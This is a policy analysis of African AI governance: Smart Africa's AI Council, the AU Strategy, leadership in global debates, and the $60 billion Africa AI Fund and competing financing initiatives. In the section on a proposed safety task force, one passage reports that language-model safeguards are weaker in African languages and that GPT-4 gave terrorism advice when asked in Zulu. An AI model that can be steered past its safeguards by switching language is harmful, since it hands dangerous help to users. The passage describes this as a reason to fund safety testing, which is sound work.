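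However, the AU also works closely with Google. On 17 February 2026 the Commission signed a memorandum of understanding with the company on AI and digital technology. According to the African Union (2026), the agreement covers infrastructure, skills, research and start-ups, as well as "policy, governance, and responsible AI frameworks". Alongside the agreement, Google announced AI training for African public officials, free access to some of its AI tools, and a goal of training three million students and teachers by 2030.

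It isn't obvious which arrangement gives Google more influence. On the Council, Google has one of fifteen seats, alongside a competitor and several people with no stake in its products, but it can help shape advice that goes to heads of state. Its memorandum with the Commission gives it direct access to the secretariat responsible for carrying out the Strategy, on subjects that include the rules for its own industry. Anyone who objects to the Council because of its company members should have similar doubts about the memorandum, so the company seats are a poor reason to prefer the AU's route, and the governments missing from the Council are a better one.

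On balance, the Council is a Smart Africa body that the AU Commission helps to run. It could become the AU's advisory board if the AU formally gave it that role, ideally letting the remaining member states take part. It would be a poor substitute for the other missing bodies. An ethics board that reviews large AI systems could hardly include employees of the companies that build them, and the coordination mechanism was meant for governments, regional organisations and AU organs.

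### The proposal for a safety task force

A month after the Kigali summit, a Brookings brief by Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, proposed that the Council take on AI safety. Little was public about the Council's agenda at the time, but they expected it to focus on innovation and avoid "regulation-heavy positions".

They argue that Africa faces some risks that developers elsewhere are unlikely to look for. In African languages, language models make more false claims than in English, and their safeguards are easier to get around. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, gave advice on committing terrorism when users asked in Zulu. Few African governments can test for such failures, and recommended timetables for building national AI governance run from twelve months to more than two years. Pooling the few available experts would be faster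 and cheaper.

Wiaterek and colleagues suggested doing this in two steps. The Council would first convene a temporary working group of African safety experts, which it could do immediately. The group would draft a common African position on AI risks, advise the Council and represent it abroad, including in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They describe Africa as excluded from that network, although Kenya was a founding member. The Council would then recommend a permanent regional task force to check that AI systems used in Africa meet safety standards and to give governments research on how the risks appear in their countries. The task force could build on existing centres such as the ILINA Program and the Wits MIND Institute.

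Neither seems to have been set up. The Council's six working groups cover infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. The governance group's remit includes standards and ethics, so it could take up safety, but there is no sign yet that it has.

The case for a shared testing team is strong, especially for smaller countries, but the Council may be the wrong host. The team would have to test products from companies including Google and Microsoft, and publish results those companies might dislike. The brief recommends that the working group have enough independence to collaborate with others, but it was published six months before the members were known. A university, or the AU's planned centre of excellence on AI safety, would have fewer conflicts of interest. That centre does not appear to exist either. In April 2026 the Peace and Security Council was still asking the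 Commission to "explore" a centre of excellence on AI in general.

### Who speaks for Africa on AI?

The Strategy gives the AU Commission the job of leading Africa's participation in global debates on AI. In practice, the most prominent Africans in those debates are two heads of government, only one of whom holds an AU post with AI in its title.

Kagame has a wider platform as co-chair of the AI for Good Global Commission. Africa holds eight seats there, according to *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission* (Whitehead, 2026), a share roughly in line with its 18 per cent of the world's population. The commission's members include ministers from Nigeria, Namibia and Togo, according to a statement by the mobile industry association GSMA. Nigeria and Togo also have ministers on the Africa AI Council. Kagame can bring African concerns to the commission, but he does not represent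 the AU, whose members have not agreed on what he should ask for.

Abiy Ahmed, Ethiopia's prime minister, does have a mandate from the AU. In February 2026 the Assembly made him its Champion for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Health, which means he promotes that cause on the AU's behalf. The post is probably about AI in health care rather than AI in general, because Africa CDC (2026), the AU's public health agency, lists it under health-sector appointments, next to a champion for maternal and child health, and promises to support the work. But its scope may be growing. Two months after the appointment, the Peace and Security Council backed Abiy's efforts in a communiqué about AI governance and security, at a meeting that Ethiopia's foreign minister chaired and the head of Ethiopia's AI institute briefed.

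That communiqué is the AU's most detailed political statement on AI since the Strategy. Ministers asked member states to speed up their national strategies and called for rules based on "meaningful human control". They supported data localisation, technology transfer and the disclosure of source code, which Google, the Commission's new partner, is unlikely to welcome. They also wanted the AU to use AI tools in its early-warning system for conflicts, while taking account of ethical concerns and limited capacity.

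Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, see the meeting as the start of a more sober approach. At its first session on AI, in June 2024, the Peace and Security Council had mostly welcomed the technology's promise. Dersso and Habu still want more attention to autonomous drones, data centres' use of water and power, lost jobs and facial recognition. They also warn that different parts of the AU are starting separate AI initiatives, and they call for a single framework across its institutions. Their warning covers only the AU, but Smart Africa's Council makes the problem worse, because the AU Commission now works with an advisory group on peace and security, a champion for health and another organisation's council.

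A common position would help more than a single spokesperson. The Peace and Security Council told the Commission to speed up work on one covering AI's effects on peace, security, democracy and development. Once the AU adopts it, Kagame, Abiy and the Commission could at least argue for the same things, whoever is at a given meeting.

### Two newer bodies

On 1 December 2026 Smart Africa and the non-profit Digital Impact Alliance launched the AI Leaders Collective in Kigali. It is meant to help the Council's six working groups by connecting them with officials, researchers and companies that have faced similar problems elsewhere. It will work in short sprints, each on one question from a working group. Africapreneurs notes that the announcement lacks dates for the first sprints and details of how Smart Africa will choose participants. If Smart Africa publishes the answers, the narrow questions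 should make results easier to check than the Council's work has been so far.

The Africa Public Interest AI Council, which emerged in October 2026, is a separate body despite the similar name. Njaaga reports in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* that it will advise governments on AI rules, public participation, local languages and data ownership. Writing ahead of Kenya's 2027 election, Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Continental Council to Scrutinise AI's Impact on Democracy in Africa* that what seems to be the same council also plans to examine how AI policies affect cultural representation and democratic processes. It is not clear whether any government has agreed to take its advice. Its interest in elections and public participation distinguishes it from Smart Africa's Council, which has no working group on democracy.

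## What is the $60 billion Africa AI Fund, and how does it fit the African Union's plan?

The Africa AI Fund (the Fund) is the largest promise in the Declaration and one of the vaguest. As of late 2026, no government, company or foundation appears to have publicly committed money to it, and nobody appears to have announced who will manage it. The Strategy also calls for a regional AI fund, so the Fund could still become part of the AU's plan, but that would require several decisions that neither the AU nor Smart Africa seems to have made.

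### What the Declaration promises

The Declaration covers the Fund in two sentences. In the text that AI Expo Africa reproduces, the Fund "will be established, leveraging public, private, and philanthropic capital" to build an African AI economy that is competitive, safe and open to everyone. It is meant to pay for AI infrastructure, the growth of African AI companies, the training of AI practitioners and research within Africa, while upholding "principles of equity and inclusion".

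The signatories did not say who would contribute or how much, who would manage the money, what legal form the Fund would take, or when it would start. It is also unclear whether the Fund would give grants, make loans, or buy shares in companies.

The $60 billion figure is ambiguous. In development finance, "leveraging" usually means using a smaller amount of public or charitable money to attract private investment. For example, if every public or charitable dollar attracted three private ones, governments and donors would need to provide $15 billion and private investors $45 billion. The signatories may instead have meant a single fund of $60 billion, which would be much harder to raise.

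No state promised any amount in the Declaration, and no parliament or AU body approved one, but many reports made the $60 billion fund sound firmer than it was. Owili, in *African countries agree on $60B AI development fund*, wrote that governments had "penned a deal to mobilize at least" that amount. Werner wrote that African leaders had pledged the fund, and Africa Is Country's *Africa and the AI race* (2025) said attendees had committed to it. ITWeb Africa's *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund* was closer to the Declaration's text, as was CIPESA's *Why It’s Not Yet Uhuru for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025), which called the Fund "prospective".

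Some coverage also credited the Fund with benefits that had been projected for AI in general. An analysis on allAfrica says the Fund seeks to lift 11 million people out of poverty and create 500,000 jobs a year by 2030. An allAfrica report from the summit gives the same numbers as a projection of what AI as a whole could do for Africa.

### Where the $60 billion came from

Nobody seems to have published a calculation behind the $60 billion figure. During the summit, Rwanda's ICT minister, Paula Ingabire, said she hoped the summit would lead to an AI fund for computing, talent and energy. allAfrica's account of her remarks gives no amount. The later list of the fund's purposes doesn't mention energy, although "AI infrastructure" could be read to include power supply.

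The $60 billion figure seems to have been at least partly meant to give Africa a number of its own to announce. The best clue is a question from Lacina Koné of Smart Africa at the Internet Governance Forum in mid-2025. According to the IGF transcript, Koné mentioned an American figure of about $500 billion and a French one of $200 billion, then asked, "What will Africa declare?" The French figure may really be the European Commission's plan to mobilise €200 billion, which Owili also compared with the Fund. However, a Moroccan official said in May 2025 that the Fund had at least been costed, according to News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). Publishing the costing, if one exists, would answer many of the Fund's critics. Until then, it's safest to treat the figure as a political target.

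Koné was clearer about the type of money, saying the Fund "should be and will be blended", with both public and private capital. He pointed to the mobile operators that own data centres in Africa, which he argued had to get into AI to survive. Shikoh Gitau of Qhala, which helped facilitate the Declaration, agreed. She thought private investors would have to pay for some of the expensive facilities, while governments and other organisations paid for computing in its early stages, because researchers and start-ups couldn't afford commercial prices. Splitting the funding this way is sensible, but it is still far from a funding plan.

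### How the Strategy would pay for AI

The African Union's Strategy is more cautious about foreign money than the Declaration. It welcomes global investment but says AI development should "primarily rely on" African governments and the African private sector, so that the continent controls its own AI capabilities. It acknowledges that financing from African companies is still insignificant. To change that, it asks member states to declare AI a national priority and raise money at home, partly through public-private partnerships. It also recommends assessing how ready countries are for AI investment and creating a toolkit to help governments and companies increase it.

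The plans for shared money are in the chapter on partnerships with the rest of the world. They include:

- a financing strategy, to speed up the AU's plan and help member states carry out their own;
- a regional fund for responsible AI, built from regional and international development funds together with private and philanthropic money;
- two forums on "Financing Responsible AI for Africa", between 2025 and 2030.

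The Strategy gives no cost estimate for any of this. The AU Commission is supposed to develop "innovative financing mechanisms", so it would presumably lead work on the regional fund, though the text does not assign this to anyone. It is unclear whether the Commission has written the financing strategy or held either forum.

The two funds are similar enough that one could serve as the other:

| | Regional fund in the Strategy | Africa AI Fund in the Declaration |
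|---|---|---|
| Size | Not given | $60 billion |
| Money | Development funds, private and philanthropic money | Public, private and philanthropic capital |
| Purpose | Responsible AI development | Infrastructure, companies, skills and research |
| In charge | Presumably the AU Commission | Not given |
| Deadline | None of its own, but the Strategy ends in 2030 | None |

### Could the Fund be the AU's regional fund?

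Neither text rules out a single fund, which would make sense because two funds would approach many of the same donors and investors. But the AU and the Fund's backers would first have to agree on several points.

The first is the AU's authority over the Fund. The Executive Council or the Assembly could adopt it as the regional fund and require regular reports. Without such a decision, the Fund might finance projects the AU wants, but the AU would have no say in which ones.

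The fund would also need eligibility rules. An AU fund should be open to all 55 members, including the three that did not sign the Declaration and the governments outside Smart Africa. If only signatories could apply, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of the continent's most populous countries, would be excluded.

If the Fund raised nearly all its money from foreign companies and foundations, it would satisfy the Declaration but fit badly with the Strategy's preference for African investment. The AU could require a minimum share of African money, or accept foreign capital as long as Africans controlled the decisions. A high minimum might keep the Fund small, because many African governments are heavily indebted. News Ghana, citing the African Development Bank, reports that public debt across the continent averaged 66 per cent of GDP in 2024, with more than twenty countries in debt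 distress or at high risk of it.

The word "responsible" would need a definition too. The Declaration's references to safety, equity and inclusion are too general for an investment manager to apply to a particular project. For example, a police force might ask for money for a facial recognition system. The Strategy lists unlawful surveillance among AI's risks, so an AU fund would need rules on when to refuse such a request.

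Finally, the Fund needs a manager. The African Development Bank is the obvious candidate because it already lends across the continent and its 54 African member states outnumber the Declaration's signatories. Smart Africa has closer ties to the Kigali initiative, but running a large investment fund would be very different from its policy work.

### The Fund in late 2026

In January 2026 News Ghana described the Fund as "largely on paper", with no binding funding formula, no public timetable and no agreed split between governments, development banks and private investors. That still seems to be true eleven months later.

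The article is less reliable about the Africa AI Council. It calls the Council's structure unclear, although Smart Africa had named the members two months earlier. It also says the Council was meant to oversee the Fund, but the Declaration gives the Council no such role. The Council has a working group on investment, which would be a natural place to plan the Fund, but Africapreneurs does not mention the Fund in its December 2026 account of the new collective that will support the working groups.

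The Gates Foundation supported the Declaration, so it seems a possible first donor to the Fund. At the launch, its Africa director, Paulin Basinga, said the foundation was "proud to support this effort" (TechArena, 2025). But he had just praised the Council and the foundation's own AI hubs, so his remark is not evidence of a pledge to the Fund.

Much of the criticism concerns corruption. News Ghana notes that more than 90 per cent of sub-Saharan countries score below the global average on Transparency International's 2024 index of perceived corruption. It argues for strict governance rules, public disclosure of investments and outside audits protected from national politics. A Senegalese official had already complained in May 2025 about the lack of transparency over the Fund's governance. The national scores are weak evidence about a fund that a development bank might run under its own rules,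 but they are a good reason to choose the manager and publish the rules before collecting any money.

Timothy Laku, a technology strategist, defended the Fund in CIO Africa's *Why GAISAfrica2025 Was Africa’s AI Inflection Point* (2025), arguing that Africa had built large financing instruments before, such as the African Development Fund, the African Development Bank's fund for low-income countries. *Statement From William Asiko* reports that this fund recently raised $11 billion, its largest replenishment ever, and that 23 African countries contributed, 19 of them for the first time. The example shows that African governments will pay into a shared fund, but the Africa AI Fund would need more than five times as much, and it has none of the older fund's staff, rules or regular donors.

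A shortage of capital may not be the main obstacle. Donald Kaberuka, a former president of the African Development Bank, said that the world has enough money for AI. UNDP's *The Promise and Challenge of AI for Africa* makes the same point and says the hard part is directing that money, for example from pension funds in ageing rich countries to African companies. This is a good argument for having a fund, but it also makes the lack of a manager a more serious problem, because pension funds are unlikely to invest before they know who will be responsible for their money.

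### Other plans to finance African AI

The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched a separate initiative, AI 10 Billion, at a forum in Nairobi in February 2026. It aimed to mobilise up to $10 billion by 2035 and create up to 40 million jobs, according to eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026).

By October the two organisations were preparing to implement the initiative. Their target is now $1 billion a year over the next decade, which could contribute to 25 million jobs (UNDP, 2026). UNDP does not explain why the jobs figure has fallen. The organisations plan to begin with five countries and expand to twenty by the end of 2027. In each country, they plan to identify where AI could raise productivity, prepare projects for financing, and bring governments and investors together. Most of the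 $10 billion still has to come from others, whom the bank and UNDP are inviting to join. But unlike the Kigali fund, AI 10 Billion has a yearly target, a method and named organisations in charge.

Neither the launch announcement nor the October release mentions Kigali or the Strategy. Both rely on the bank's own 2025 report, which estimates that AI could add $1 trillion to Africa's GDP by 2035. This is surprising because the bank contributed to the Strategy, and AI 10 Billion would pay for much of what the AU wants, including data infrastructure and skills. The omission suggests that nobody has asked the bank to run the Africa AI Fund, or that the bank prefers its own plan.

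In November 2026 Akinwumi Adesina, who led the African Development Bank until 2025, proposed a different fund, worth $10 billion, for frontier technology (Odoh, 2026, *Former AfDB President Adesina Proposes $10bn To Fund Africa’s AI Technology*). It would be the "anchor" for raising $50 billion over ten years for science, technology and industry. *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (Whitehead, 2026) calls it the Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund. In his quoted description, Adesina mentions neither Kigali nor the Strategy. His total is close to the Declaration's, but he separates the core fund from the larger sum it should attract, a distinction that would have improved the Declaration.

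Foreign governments are also funding African AI. The United Arab Emirates is backing a $1 billion initiative for education, agriculture and infrastructure, according to Njaaga's *UAE commits $1 billion to AI projects in Africa*. With so many separate plans, there is some risk that the Africa AI Fund will only count investments made by others. It could then reach $60 billion on paper even if all of those investments would have happened without it.

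### How much is $60 billion?

The Declaration does not give a period for spending the money. Over ten years, $60 billion would come to $6 billion a year, six times the yearly target of AI 10 Billion. News Ghana puts Africa's yearly shortfall in infrastructure funding at $68–100 billion, so the entire Fund would cover less than one year of it, and $6 billion a year would cover 6 to 9 per cent. The Fund could pay for a lot of computing, but not also for fixing the electricity supply that computing depends on.

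Start-ups could receive too much money at once. According to the same article, African start-ups raised a little over $200 million for AI in two years, or about $100 million a year. If the Fund gave them a tenth of its $6 billion a year, they would receive $600 million, about six times as much. There may not be enough good companies to invest in, and most of the established ones are in the four countries that already receive most of the investment. A first round of one or two billion dollars, with a named manager and published results, would be easier to raise and to spend well.
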